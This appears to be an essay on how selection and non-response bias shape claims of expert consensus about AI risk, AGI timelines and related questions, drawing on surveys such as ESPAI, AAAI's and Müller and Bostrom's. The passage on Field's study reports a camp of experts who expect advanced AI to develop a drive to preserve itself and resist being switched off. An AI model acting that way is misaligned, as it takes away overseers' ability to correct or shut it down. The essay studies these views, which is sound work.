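# Selection effects in expert consensus on contested AI questions

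## What a claim of expert consensus on AI says

Academics have surveyed AI researchers about the future of their field since at least 2009, and journalists and policymakers now routinely cite the results. Most of the questions concern things nobody can yet settle by observation, such as how soon machines will match people at every task, how likely advanced AI is to cause a catastrophe, or whether a computer could have experiences. Readers get a count of opinions instead of an answer, often reported as "experts agree" or "most researchers think". The value of such a claim depends on who the experts were and how they came to be included. A selection effect is the distortion that arises when the way people enter a group is related to the opinion being measured.

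Three survey results show the difficulty. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) reports an October 2023 survey of researchers who had published at leading AI venues. They gave a median probability of 5% to an extremely bad long-run outcome from advanced AI, such as human extinction, and medians of 5% or 10% when asked directly about extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026), by a team at University College London, found that only 3% of the researchers surveyed in mid-2024 named existential risk as their greatest worry about AI. In a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025), 76% of respondents thought that scaling up current AI approaches was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce artificial general intelligence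 (AGI), roughly an AI that matches or surpasses human cognition.

Anyone could turn each of these into a sentence beginning "AI researchers believe", but the three sentences would not fit together well. All three are also too old to show what researchers think in late 2026.

### From a profession to a percentage

Survey methodologists distinguish between the target population, the sampling frame and the sample. The target population is everyone whose opinion the claim is about. For "most AI researchers", that means everyone who does AI research, including people in companies who never publish. The sampling frame is the list from which the organisers invite people. No complete list of AI researchers exists, so organisers compile a substitute from conference proceedings or preprint servers, and anyone missing from it cannot be counted. The sample is the people drawn from the frame, though many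 write-ups use the word for those who answered.

The response rate is the share of invited people who took part, which can mean either starting or finishing the questionnaire. O'Donovan's team invited 99,516 authors and reported a response rate of 7.6%, which matches the 7,595 who started the questionnaire. The 5,318 who finished it make up 5.3% of those invited. An opt-in sample is a group of volunteers with no known chance of selection, such as people who follow a link in a newsletter. The usual margin of error doesn't apply to an opt-in sample, because calculating it requires knowing each person's chance of selection.

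The AAAI survey illustrates these terms. Francesca Rossi, then the association's president, picked 24 experienced researchers to write a report on 17 topics in AI research. She also wanted to include "the opinion of the entire AAAI community", so the association ran a survey alongside the panel. That community is the target population. Of the 475 respondents, about 20% were students, and just over half were in North America. 67% gave academia as their main affiliation, and 19% gave a corporate research environment. Rossi's introduction does not include the number of people invited, so readers cannot calculate the response rate from it.

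Respondents then chose which topics to answer questions about. Slightly over 55% answered the questions on reasoning, and 31% answered those on embodied AI (robots and other systems that act in the physical world). The chapter on ethics and safety reports percentages such as 58.75, 49.38 and 71.88, which are consistent with 160 respondents. If the share who answered the AGI questions was in the same range, the 76% represents roughly 110 to 200 people.

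The report acknowledges this bias more openly in one chapter than in another. The chapter on embodied AI describes the respondents as "self-selected" and includes a reminder to keep the bias in mind. The chapter on reasoning states that the AAAI community "appears to strongly agree" on the importance of reasoning, based on answers from people who had chosen reasoning as a topic they wanted to discuss. Of those people, 79% said the topic was relevant to their own research, as would be expected given that they chose it.

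Some coverage went beyond the report's claim. AIhub's *Report on the future of AI research* (2025) described the responses as "community feedback", which seems about right. The headline of The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* generalized from the respondents to the whole profession and narrowed current AI approaches to language models. The full headline of Landymore's *Majority of AI Researchers Say Tech Industry Is Pouring Billions*, in Futurism, ends with "Into a Dead End", which is a verdict on an investment strategy. Someone can doubt that scaling will produce AGI and still expect it to produce a great deal of useful software.

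### Where selection enters

Selection begins with who becomes an expert, long before anyone sends an invitation. In *Experts* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman points out that established authorities certify newcomers who have mastered the methods, and who know or believe the propositions, that those authorities consider fundamental. Some of the agreement among people with credentials is therefore a condition of getting the credentials. The AAAI report describes a similar sorting in AI. After several "winters" brought on by over-promising, the field learned to avoid speculating about the future, and outsiders such as the philosopher Nick Bostrom took over that role. So for years, people who wanted to think about the long-run dangers of AI had a reason to do it outside AI departments. That division of labour skews polls of academic AI researchers and polls of people who work on AI risk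 in opposite directions.

The next selection effect comes from who is invited. A sampling frame built from conference papers leaves out engineers who do not publish, and one built from a society's membership list leaves out anyone who never joined. An expert panel is even more selective, since one person or a small committee usually chooses whom to invite, as Rossi did.

People then decide whether to answer. Their interest in the topic, free time, and trust in the organisers all affect that decision, and any of these may correlate with the opinion being studied. A researcher who thinks talk of extinction is silly might delete an email from a group known for worrying about it, or might equally respond to register dissent. Readers cannot tell from the published percentages which happened more often.

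Finally, some participants drop out. Three in ten of the people who started the London questionnaire did not complete it, and in studies with repeated rounds, participants can also drop out between rounds. Letting participants choose their own topics, as the AAAI survey did, has a similar effect, because each figure comes only from people who were interested enough to answer. A small number of answers to a question does not by itself indicate this problem. Grace and colleagues also put many of their questions to only a fraction of participants, but they assigned the questions at random, so a participant's interest in a question did not affect who received it.

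### Three meanings of "consensus"

Suppose that selection had done no harm at any of these points. The word "consensus" would still cover three different states of affairs.

Expert consensus can mean a majority view, as with the AAAI figure of 76%. A majority figure measures how many people hold a view, not how strongly they hold it or how they reached it.

A claim of consensus can mean that nearly everyone gives about the same answer. A median doesn't show this, since any set of numbers has one, however scattered. In the survey by Grace and colleagues, the median answer was 5%, but the mean answer to the same question was 9%, and 38% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome. A narrow confidence interval around an average doesn't show agreement either, because the interval shrinks as more people answer, even if they disagree as much as ever. Grace and colleagues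 warn readers about this in their chart of forecasts for human-level machines, where the interval for 2023 is thinner than the one for 2022 only because the sample was larger.

Expert consensus can also mean independent convergence, in which people who worked on a question by separate routes reach the same answer. Readers tend to take "experts agree" in this sense. Of these states, only independent convergence gives an outsider strong evidence that the answer is correct, and polls do not normally measure it.

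### Why independence carries the weight

Goldman's paper is about a novice who must choose between rival experts but doesn't know enough to judge their claims directly. Goldman argues that counting the other experts on each side can be a poor way to choose, using the example of a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. Each follower is exactly as reliable as the guru, but their agreement adds nothing to the evidence the novice already had from the guru.

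The proof is short. Let H be a hypothesis, and let X and Y be two experts who believe it. The evidential force of X's belief is a likelihood ratio, the probability that X would believe H if it were true divided by the probability that X would believe it if it were false:

P(X believes H | H true) / P(X believes H | H false)

When the novice learns that Y believes H as well, the ratio gains a second factor:

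P(Y believes H | X believes H, H true) / P(Y believes H | X believes H, H false)

For a blind follower, both parts of that factor equal 1, so the factor is 1 and changes nothing. The factor is also 1 if Y agrees with X only 80% of the time, but equally often whether X is right or wrong, because 0.8 divided by 0.8 is 1. Goldman calls such a person a non-discriminating reflector. Y's agreement adds weight only if Y is more likely to share X's belief when it is true than when it is false.

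Suppose, for illustration, that each expert has an 80% chance of believing H if it is true and a 40% chance if it is false. Learning that one expert believes H then doubles the odds that H is true. Learning that ten do multiplies the odds by 1,024 if their beliefs are related only because each responds to whether H is true. If nine of the ten merely reflect the tenth's belief, the odds only double, though a survey would record ten out of ten in both cases.

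Experts can talk to each other and still be independent in this sense. Goldman describes two ways Y can be independent of X. Y may bypass X, say by running a separate experiment, or Y may hear X's reasons, look for objections that X never considered, and agree with X after finding that they fail. Y counts as independent because, either way, Y would have had some chance of noticing if X had been wrong. A small group can therefore outweigh a large one if its members are more reliable and less dependent on each other. In Goldman's example, creation scientists would not deserve more credence than evolutionary scientists merely by outnumbering them.

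The philosopher John Pollock objected to Goldman that when a novice knows of no link between two experts, the reasonable default is to treat their opinions as independent and add them up. Goldman replied that the default should not be independence, because people in one field very commonly take their views, directly or indirectly, from the same few others. His reply looks right for AI, at least on questions such as the chance of extinction, where researchers have no experiment to run and draw much of their reasoning from a handful of well-known arguments.

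Boaz Miller, in *When is consensus knowledge based?*, thinks Goldman is wrong to ask for independence among experts. Critical discussion makes experts depend on one another, yet people reasonably trust a conclusion more after it. Members of large research groups divide up the work and rely on each other's results, which also creates dependence but tends to produce better answers. Isolated individuals can reach the same conclusion for reasons that contradict each other.

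Miller proposes asking instead whether shared knowledge is the best explanation of the agreement. Experts might also agree through luck, a shared bias, or a decision to present a united front. As an example of a united front, Miller cites a 1956 US National Academy of Sciences report on atomic radiation. The geneticists who drafted it hid serious disagreements about safe doses, partly because they feared that physicists would otherwise claim the subject.

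In Miller's account, shared knowledge is the best explanation for a consensus to the degree that three conditions all hold: the parties use the same basic concepts and standards of evidence, varied lines of evidence all appear to support the conclusion, and the people who agree are socially diverse, including in who pays them. To show why diversity matters, Miller imagines a consensus that passive smoking is harmless, supported by several kinds of studies that all turn out to have been funded by tobacco companies.

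A large and varied group of experts can still agree on something false, because different biases can push in the same direction. For about thirty years from the mid-1950s, medical researchers wrongly agreed that excess stomach acid caused peptic ulcers. The agreement had three causes that had little to do with one another: an eminent scientist had published an apparent refutation of the rival bacterial theory, accepted physiology suggested that bacteria could not live in the stomach, and drug companies earned more from a chronic illness than they would from a single course of antibiotics. Barry Marshall infected himself with the bacteria in 1984 to challenge the consensus, and later shared a Nobel Prize for the work.

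A poll on AGI may not meet even the requirement of shared concepts. Miller borrows the philosopher Steve Fuller's idea of an accidental consensus, in which each person forms the same belief separately and for private reasons. The standard example is agreement among a random group of survey respondents. Pollsters do not usually check that everyone understood the question in the same way, so respondents with quite different things in mind can all tick "unlikely". Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025), in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, list an "Illusion of Consensus" among the traps that talk of AGI makes worse. The AAAI figure might still reflect a real shared judgement about the limits of current methods, but the percentage cannot establish that unless we also know what the respondents meant and what evidence they were relying on.

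### What experts believe and what is true

People run expert surveys for two purposes that are easy to confuse. One is to find out what experts believe, which matters in its own right, for instance to a government that wants to know whether a few famous voices represent the profession. The other is to find out what is true, using the experts' beliefs as evidence. O'Donovan and colleagues designed their survey for the first purpose, and they criticise the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues for treating researchers as if they had special knowledge of the future. Grace and colleagues claim less than this criticism suggests. They describe their respondents as experts in AI research rather than in forecasting, and they do not regard the predictions as a reliable guide to objective truth.

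Selection can make a consensus claim unreliable as a measure of what a group believes, or as evidence about the question itself, without affecting the other use. A random sample of creation scientists, all of whom responded, would accurately measure what creation scientists believe but give almost no evidence about the origin of species. The selection happened when people joined the group, so a response rate can't detect it. Conversely, a dozen people picked for their record of accurate predictions would be useless for estimating what AI researchers think, but they might still be better at predicting what will happen. Goldman suggests that track records may be a novice's best evidence, because anyone can eventually check some claims that only specialists can assess today, such as the date of a distant eclipse.

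## Deciding who counts as an expert

Survey organisers have to decide which people count as experts before they can invite anyone. No single profession has expertise in all the big questions about AI. Computer scientists may know best how soon machines could do every job, but economists know more about how soon employers would let them. The chance of a catastrophe depends on what companies, governments and criminals do as well as on the technology.

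Answers to the same question can vary greatly depending on who is surveyed. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a US nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), 70% of 1,001 US voters agreed with the sentence in a July 2023 poll, but about 40% of 273 Harvard undergraduates did in a 2024 survey. The surveys also differed in date and setting, which may explain some of the gap.

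### Whom each list admits

Survey organisers most often choose people who have published at machine-learning conferences. Grace and colleagues did this for the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), a series run by the research group AI Impacts, and Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues (2021) did the same with top AI conferences. These researchers' names are public, and reviewers have already checked their technical work. Zhang and colleagues add that these researchers help shape how AI is governed, for instance by acting against uses they consider unethical. But conference reviewers don't test whether researchers understand labour markets or international politics.

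Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, used a broader list of presenters and authors at 21 AI-related conferences. It included people who work on business applications, social impacts and ethics as well as technical subjects. Pew surveyed 1,013 of these experts in 2024, all living in the United States, according to the survey company SSRS in *How the US Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*. Someone who studies discrimination by hiring software could count as an "AI expert" for Pew but never be invited to take part in ESPAI.

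Other organisers look for people who have worked on AI risks. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a Delphi study, in which a panel answers anonymously over several rounds and sees the group's answers between rounds. Of its 272 experts, 98.9% had at least two years' experience of AI risk work. People who consider a danger imaginary rarely spend two years working on it, so a rule like this probably excludes most of the firmest sceptics. Among those who named an employer, 44.9% worked at a university and only nine people (4.0%) worked at a frontier AI company, one that builds the most advanced models.

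*Studying People to Study AI* (2026) surveyed 93 people, who only had to identify themselves as working on research relevant to AI safety and ethics. The organisers wanted to include independent researchers, governance practitioners who may not publish, and people who feel excluded by narrow definitions of AI safety. With such an open rule, nobody knows how many people qualified or what share of them answered.

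A list of experts can also suit some questions in a survey but not others. In *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI's Future. Here Are the Takeaways*, Brandt and Segal report on a survey by the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), a US think tank, that asked foreign policy experts about AI in 2035. More than 80% of respondents expected fragmented governance, which is a subject foreign policy experts study. They split 46% to 54% on whether only a few actors would be able to develop frontier AI. Brandt and Segal think this split probably reflects a disagreement about whether larger models, more data and more computing power will keep improving performance, and a career in foreign policy is not much help in judging that.

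The table compares five common lists. Its entries follow from how people get onto each list, not from measurements of their views.

| List | Who gets in | Who is missing | Questions it suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authors at machine-learning venues | People who publish on building and training models | Engineers who don't publish, most social scientists | What current methods can and can't do |
| Authors at AI ethics venues | Researchers on fairness, accountability and social harm | Most people who train large models | Harms from systems already in use |
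| Risk and governance specialists | People who have spent years on AI's dangers or on policy | People who looked at the subject briefly and dismissed it | How things could go wrong, and what policies might help |
| Staff of AI companies | People who see unreleased models | People who refuse to work there | Progress over the next year or two |
| Economists | People who study jobs, growth and the spread of technology | People who know the systems from inside | Adoption, wages, productivity |

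### Müller and Bostrom's four groups

For *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) sent a questionnaire to about 550 people from four lists in 2012 and 2013, which makes it possible to see what each list contributed. They asked about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), defined as a machine that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. ESPAI later used the same term with a more demanding definition, under which machines must do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

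Two of the groups had attended conferences that Müller or both men had organised or hosted. One group came from a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI. They were mostly theorists, often critical of claims that AI would progress easily. The other came from two meetings on artificial general intelligence. They thought the field should return to that goal, and most did technical work. The remaining groups were the members of the Greek AI association and the 100 most-cited living authors in AI.

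| Group | Replies / invited | Year by which HLMI has a 50% chance (median) | Chance of superintelligence within 30 years of HLMI (median) | Chance that HLMI's long-run effect is "extremely bad" (mean) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophy of AI conference | 43 / 88 | 2048 | 60% | 18% |
| AGI conferences | 72 / 111 | 2040 | 90% | 24% |
| Greek AI association | 26 / 250 | 2050 | 55% | 6% |
| Most-cited authors | 29 / 100 | 2050 | 50% | 8% |
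| All | 170 / 549 | 2040 | 75% | 18% |

The choice of list made little difference to the date, since the four medians fall within ten years of one another. It made a large difference to the estimate of harm, with the AGI group rating an extremely bad outcome four times as likely as the Greek group did. The overall figure of 18% leans towards the AGI group because its members made up 20% of the people invited but 42% of the replies. Weighting each group's average by the number of people invited would lower the figure to about 12%. Müller and Bostrom write in their summary that experts put the chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome at about one in three. The two conference groups gave 35% and 36%, and the two technical groups gave 19% and 21%.

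Müller and Bostrom also left some doubters' answers out of their averages. Asked when HLMI would be 90% likely, 28 respondents ticked "never", and the median of 2075 does not include those answers.

Müller and Bostrom knew that sceptics might not reply, and had urged people to answer even if they thought the exercise was misguided. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher who had criticised AI for decades and had given a keynote at the philosophy conference, still refused, saying "I wouldn't think of responding to such a biased questionnaire" and that any discussion of imminent superintelligence was misguided. To find out whether other non-respondents felt the same way, Müller and Bostrom picked 28 of them at random, 11 from the philosophy conference and 17 from the most-cited authors, and sent them personal emails pressing them to respond, which three did.

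Of the three who replied, the two from the group of most-cited authors expected HLMI earlier than that group had. The philosophy participant's date was later than the philosophy group's median but earlier than its mean. Müller and Bostrom acknowledged that the sample was very small, and said they had found no support for the worry that non-respondents expected later dates. Three replies could hardly have provided such support. The other 25 had turned down a personal appeal, and anyone among the 28 who shared Dreyfus's opinion of the questionnaire was probably one of them.

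### Field's two camps

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked experts what they knew about AI safety and what they thought of it. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe.) Field emailed 1,090 people, and 111 (about 10%) responded. The mailing list was mostly authors at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, plus about 100 doctoral students, about 20 LinkedIn contacts, and researchers from the AI safety fellowship in Cambridge where Field was doing the study. The fellowship supplied most of the safety researchers, and the published percentages and averages are consistent with a group of only seven or eight.

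The respondents fell into two clusters. One saw AI as a controllable tool and tended to think that future AIs would have no goals of their own, that people could always turn off a misbehaving system, and that catastrophic risks are overstated. The other saw advanced AI as an uncontrollable agent that would develop a drive to preserve itself. On a five-point scale of agreement that catastrophic risks are overstated, safety researchers averaged 1.57, academics 3.27 and people in industry 3.57.

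People who were more familiar with safety research tended to be more concerned. "Instrumental convergence" is the idea that AIs with very different goals would pursue some of the same sub-goals, such as staying switched on. Of the whole sample, 63% had never heard of it or had only heard the name. The better people knew the idea, the less they agreed that the risks are overstated, but the correlation was weak (−0.23) and accounted for about 5% of the variation in answers. The gap was wider on whether we can always turn AIs off. Among people familiar with "scalable oversight", meaning ways to supervise systems more capable than their supervisors, 15% agreed that we can, against 41% of everyone else.

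Field suggests that some scepticism comes from not knowing the research. The same correlation between knowledge and worry would appear if people who were already worried had read about the subject while everyone else worked on other things. Recruiting from a safety fellowship would also strengthen it, by adding a few people who are both well-read and worried.

### Entering a field and learning within it

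Researchers who specialize in AI risk are more worried about it than most other AI researchers. Their critics say that almost everyone who enters the field is already worried, so the specialists' agreement shows only who chose to enter it. The specialists can answer that they have examined the arguments more closely than anyone else and found them sound. Both could be partly right. A student might also enter the field already worried because they had studied an argument for AI risk and found it convincing.

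The critics' explanation also applies to people who build AI. Someone who thought the work might kill everyone would have a good reason to choose another career, and those who stay have reasons to hope the danger is small. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist, lists some of these reasons in *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021), including fears that talk of risk will lead to lost funding, regulation or slower projects. A review, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), warns that expert surveys may over-represent researchers who are optimistic about the field's potential. But such researchers don't always believe AI is safe. In Müller and Bostrom's survey, the AGI group expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) soonest, mostly did technical work, and gave the highest probability of an extremely bad outcome.

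Each camp also questions whether the other is qualified. Yampolskiy reports the objection that many leading safety researchers don't write code and so can't judge the risk. Yampolskiy responds, in a passage Field quotes, that knowing computer vision doesn't make someone an expert on AI safety, just as a software developer isn't necessarily a cybersecurity expert. Yampolskiy is not neutral, having put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe at 99%. Field's results give both camps some support, since the safety researchers knew less about some machine-learning concepts and most of the academics didn't know the safety concepts.

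Philosophers have had a similar argument about religion, with more data. In the 2009 PhilPapers survey of professional philosophers, 72.3% of specialists in the philosophy of religion were theists, compared with 11.6% of other philosophers (De Cruz 2018, *Religious beliefs and philosophical views*). *Does It Matter What Philosophers Think?* cites a figure of 69.5% for the specialists and argues that they are the relevant experts on God. On that view, the fact that most philosophers are atheists doesn't by itself establish an expert consensus for atheism. The essay concedes that religious people are more likely to choose the specialism. But selection may also have shaped the rest of the profession, if religious students tend to avoid philosophy or leave it.

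De Cruz asked philosophers of religion how they came to the subject and whether their beliefs had changed. She recruited volunteers through a mailing list and philosophy blogs, and analysed 139 responses. Respondents could give several reasons for entering the field; 43.9% mentioned religious upbringing or identity, and 33.1% mentioned philosophical interest. Seventeen had gone from belief to non-belief, and 13 had gone the other way.

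Those counts make philosophy seem to favour atheism slightly. Rasmussen (2022), in *Does Studying Philosophy Make You an Atheist?*, objected that most respondents were theists, so more people could lose their faith than gain it. Rasmussen therefore used rates instead, dividing the 17 who left theism by 85 theists to get 20%. The objection is good, but the 85 are those who were theists when they answered the survey, so they exclude the 17 who had already left.

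De Cruz's other figures allow a better estimate. Of the 85 current theists, 11 had once been atheists or agnostics. Of the 33 current atheists and agnostics, 12 had once been believers. If nobody switched more than once, 86 of these 118 people started out as believers. About 14% of the original believers left religion and 34% of the original non-believers joined it, but the total number of believers barely changed because there were so many more of them to begin with.

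Most of the theist majority seem to have already been theists when they entered the field, as the selection explanation predicts. However, the survey could not include people who lost their faith and then moved to another subject, and some respondents were probably describing changes in belief from long before they specialised.

People within a field also change their minds for reasons other than evidence. De Cruz discusses "irrelevant influences", which affect a belief without bearing on whether it is true. She cites the philosopher G. A. Cohen, who noticed that most Oxford graduate students of his generation accepted a distinction between two kinds of truth that most Harvard students rejected. Presumably the Oxford students had not found better evidence. A newcomer to an AI safety group or an AI company could pick up the local view in the same way.

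### Evidence that could settle the dispute

The most direct test for selection effects would be to ask doctoral students about AI risk in their first week, before they choose a topic, and see years later who went into safety and who went into building more capable systems. The 2009 PhilPapers data allow a rough version of this test for religion. Among graduate students specialising in the philosophy of religion, 33 of 43 accepted or leaned towards theism, compared with 34 of 47 faculty specialists. The samples are small and the two groups are different people, but there is no sign that years of specialist work produced the theist majority.

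Following the same people over time shows whether they change their minds. Among philosophers who answered the PhilPapers survey in both 2009 and 2020, support for most positions shifted by less than two percentage points overall. The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) repeatedly surveys a panel about AI, but its members were already experts when they joined, so it can't show what they believed before they entered their fields. Researchers also can't tell whether panelists changed their minds because of evidence or came to agree with their colleagues unless they ask for reasons.

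Another approach is to assign people to study the arguments, so that their existing worries don't determine who reads what. Field tried this on a small scale, randomly giving each participant one of four short readings. Three were warnings about advanced technology, and the fourth was a magazine article that didn't mention AGI or existential risk. Concern rose slightly afterwards, but the data were too weak to show that the readings had any effect. Only 87 people reached the final third of the survey, about 22 per reading, and none spent more than a few minutes on the text. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* covers a longer exposure, but people who attend such an event have chosen to hear about the subject.

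A stronger experiment would draw machine-learning researchers at random and pay half of them to spend several weeks studying the best arguments from both sides. The other half would study something unrelated, and everyone would answer the same questions again some months later. Both sides are needed because a course consisting only of warnings would probably make people more worried even if the warnings were wrong. Even a large shift would show only that the arguments persuade well-informed people. By Goldman's test, their agreement would count as evidence only if the arguments would have persuaded fewer of them if the risk were not real.

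### Choosing and recording the list

Organisers should start by naming the skill needed to answer the question. If they want to know whether a training method will keep working at larger scale, they need people who have trained large models. If they want to know how soon hospitals will use AI for diagnosis, they need people who understand how hospitals buy equipment. They should usually split up a question about catastrophe, because people who can judge what a system might do often can't judge how governments would respond. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* notes that experts have no track record of predicting AGI itself, so no list of experts can guarantee skill at it. Organisers don't need to name a skill if they only want to find out what AI researchers believe.

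The organisers should then write down the list's rules, and ideally publish them, before seeing any results. Otherwise they can too easily find a reason to decide that a group with awkward answers wasn't expert. The rules should cover where the names come from, who qualifies, how to combine the groups, and how to handle answers such as "never" and people who are on two lists. Müller and Bostrom sent such people one questionnaire but counted their answers in each group.

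The report should give each group's results separately, along with how many people were invited and how many answered. The organisers need to invite enough members of each group that matters to the question, because nine company employees or seven safety researchers are too few for a meaningful percentage. When the groups disagree, their separate figures should come before any combined one, which will depend heavily on how many people from each group happened to reply. The organisers can also easily ask respondents when they began working on AI risk and what they thought of it beforehand. People misremember their old opinions, but readers could use the answers to at least attempt a before-and-after count like the one possible with De Cruz's figures.

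## Estimating how far self-selection moves a result

Most experts invited to take a survey will probably not respond, however good the invitation list is. Non-response bias is the error that results when those who don't answer hold different views from those who do. It can't be observed directly, because the non-respondents' views are unknown. But simple arithmetic can show how large it might be, and how large it would have to be to overturn a finding. This calculation requires the number of people who could have answered. Signed statements have no such number, so they can't support claims about what most experts think.

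### Signed statements

The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) named some of the people who had signed its sentence on extinction risk, including the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind and the Turing Award winners Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. TIME pointed out that nobody from Meta had signed, although Meta had one of the field's leading AI divisions. Meta's researchers may have disagreed with the sentence, the organisers may have failed to reach them, or the company may have discouraged them from signing. The list of names would look the same in each case.

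In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. Bloomberg Government's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) describes superintelligence as AI vastly more capable than humans. Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, lists Hinton and Bengio among the first signatories, but also the broadcaster Glenn Beck and the actor Stephen Fry. The Center for AI Safety reported over 50,000 signatures, and the Future of Life Institute later counted 134,015. Few of these people can be AI experts, so the total is weak evidence of scientific opinion. The signatories want the ban to last until there is "broad scientific consensus" that developers can proceed safely, but more signatures couldn't show whether scientists had reached that consensus.

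*Pacing the Frontier*, a letter from July 2026, came from a much narrower group. It asks the US government to help build tools for slowing AI development if that ever becomes necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). According to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026), all 1,134 people who had signed by the first day worked at companies building frontier models. The list, which the GitHub user akrolsmir saved that evening (2026, *Pacing the Frontier*), includes several chief scientists, but also a recruiter and an account executive. Anthropic's staff supplied 533 of the signatures, OpenAI's 330, Google's 191 and Meta's 62. Of all the signatories, 267 withheld their names.

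Anthropic therefore accounts for 47% of the signatures and Google for 17%, although Google employs far more people. Anthropic's staff may well like the idea more. The letter may also have circulated more widely there, or people may have felt safer signing because their chief executive had. According to thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, OpenAI also publicly supported the letter's aim. Even a headcount for each company wouldn't settle the matter, because the people who didn't sign include both opponents and people who never saw the letter. Willison (2026) reports 1,324 signatures by 2 August. Such counts tend to rise whatever most employees think, because opponents can't vote against a letter.

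A list of names is still good evidence that a view exists among qualified people. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Katja Grace, who leads the ESPAI surveys, writes that people have often assumed nobody who works in AI worries about extinction. One well-qualified signatory is enough to refute that. A list also gives a minimum number of supporters for its exact wording, but it doesn't show what share of the profession they make up or whether they agree on anything else. The Decoder noted that the signatories of the July letter, which doesn't ask for a pause, disagree with one another. The same limits apply to the 2023 letter against integrated information theory, a theory of consciousness.

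### How ESPAI recruited its respondents

Unlike the letters, ESPAI has a known number of invitations. For the 2023 edition, Grace and colleagues collected about 21,800 names from the previous year's papers at six leading AI venues and found email addresses for 20,066 of them. Of these, 1,607 failed, leaving 18,459 working addresses. In total, 2,778 people answered at least one question, a response rate of 15%.

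The organisers tried to attract people for reasons unrelated to their opinions. The invitation gave the topic as "the future of AI progress" and didn't mention risk. It named some of the organisers and their institutions and linked to earlier surveys, so a curious recipient could have found out more. The team sent an advance notice and at least four reminders. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) describes a pilot in which the team offered payment to 1,003 randomly chosen people and none to another 1,003. The group offered payment responded at a substantially higher rate, so the team then offered everyone $50, or an equivalent such as a charitable donation, for a survey that took about 16 minutes.

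About 95% of people who started the survey finished it, and on average 96% of those who saw a question answered it. AI Impacts considers a worst case in which the 5% who dropped out were the least worried of all, and the least worried 5% of those who remained skipped the extinction question. The median answer would still be 5%, so any serious bias must come from people who never started the survey.

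### Comparing respondents with non-respondents

Grace and colleagues looked up public information on random samples of 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents. People who worked in industry were 61% as common among the respondents as among the non-respondents, and women were 66% as common. Authors with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to respond as the average invitee, and people in Asia were 84% as likely.

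These gaps don't seem to have moved the risk results much. Academics and industry researchers gave the same median probability of extinction or similar disempowerment, 5%. Among respondents with at least 1,000 citations, 59% gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance, compared with 58% of all respondents. People who had studied in Asia gave a higher median for extinction, 10%, so including more of them would have raised the estimate. The clearest sign in the other direction is that 48% of people with 20 or more years in their field gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance.

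A comparison like this can only detect bias related to facts on public web pages. Two professors may have the same employer, seniority and citation count but disagree completely about extinction risk. If only the worried one replies, the comparison will not detect the bias.

*Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) gives some reason for caution. It reports a 2019 survey sent to all 2,652 authors from two leading conferences, whose organisers compared respondents with non-respondents and found no "concerning levels of response bias". According to Grace and colleagues, respondents' median probability for an extremely bad outcome was 2%, whereas ESPAI's was 5% in 2016, 2022 and 2023. Estimates could have fallen in 2019 and then risen again, but it seems at least as likely that the two surveys attracted somewhat different people, or that some other difference between the questionnaires affected the answers.

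### The size of the bias and its limits

Let r be the response rate. The average view of everyone invited combines the respondents' average, with weight r, and the non-respondents' average, with weight 1 − r. Subtracting this overall average from the respondents' average gives the bias:

bias = (1 − r) × (respondent mean − non-respondent mean)

For a yes-or-no opinion, the means are percentages. The organisers put one version of the extinction question to a random half of participants, and 47% of that half gave at least a 10% chance that AI will cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. If only 37% of the non-respondents would have said the same, the bias would be 0.85 × 10, or 8.5 percentage points, and the true figure for everyone invited would be 38.5%.

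The formula also shows why a response rate alone is a poor measure of bias. AI Impacts defends ESPAI's 15% rate by citing a review of 199 surveys with a median rate of 26%, in which surveys sent to more than 20,000 people could expect about 10%. A 15% rate is therefore normal for a survey of ESPAI's size, but the bias could still be large. Critics point out that some medical journals expect at least 60%. Even at that rate, 40% of any difference between respondents and non-respondents would remain as bias, while a survey with a 15% rate would have no bias if the two groups held the same views.

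We can calculate limits on the share of researchers invited to ESPAI who hold the view without assuming anything about the non-respondents. If none of the non-respondents held it, the share would be 0.15 × 47%, or about 7%. If all of them did, it would be 7% plus the missing 85%, or 92%. With a 60% response rate and the same 47%, the limits would be 28% and 68%, which is still a wide range.

Neither extreme is believable. The 7% figure would be correct only if every researcher who held the view replied, compared with about 9% of the others. But narrowing the range requires an assumption about the people who didn't answer, and readers can judge whether that assumption is reasonable.

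### Correcting for a response ratio

The response ratio, k, is a convenient way to state that assumption. It is how many times likelier people with a view are to take part than people without it. Suppose that a share p of the invited people hold the view and that they answer at rate a, while everyone else answers at rate b. Then k = a / b, and the odds among respondents are:

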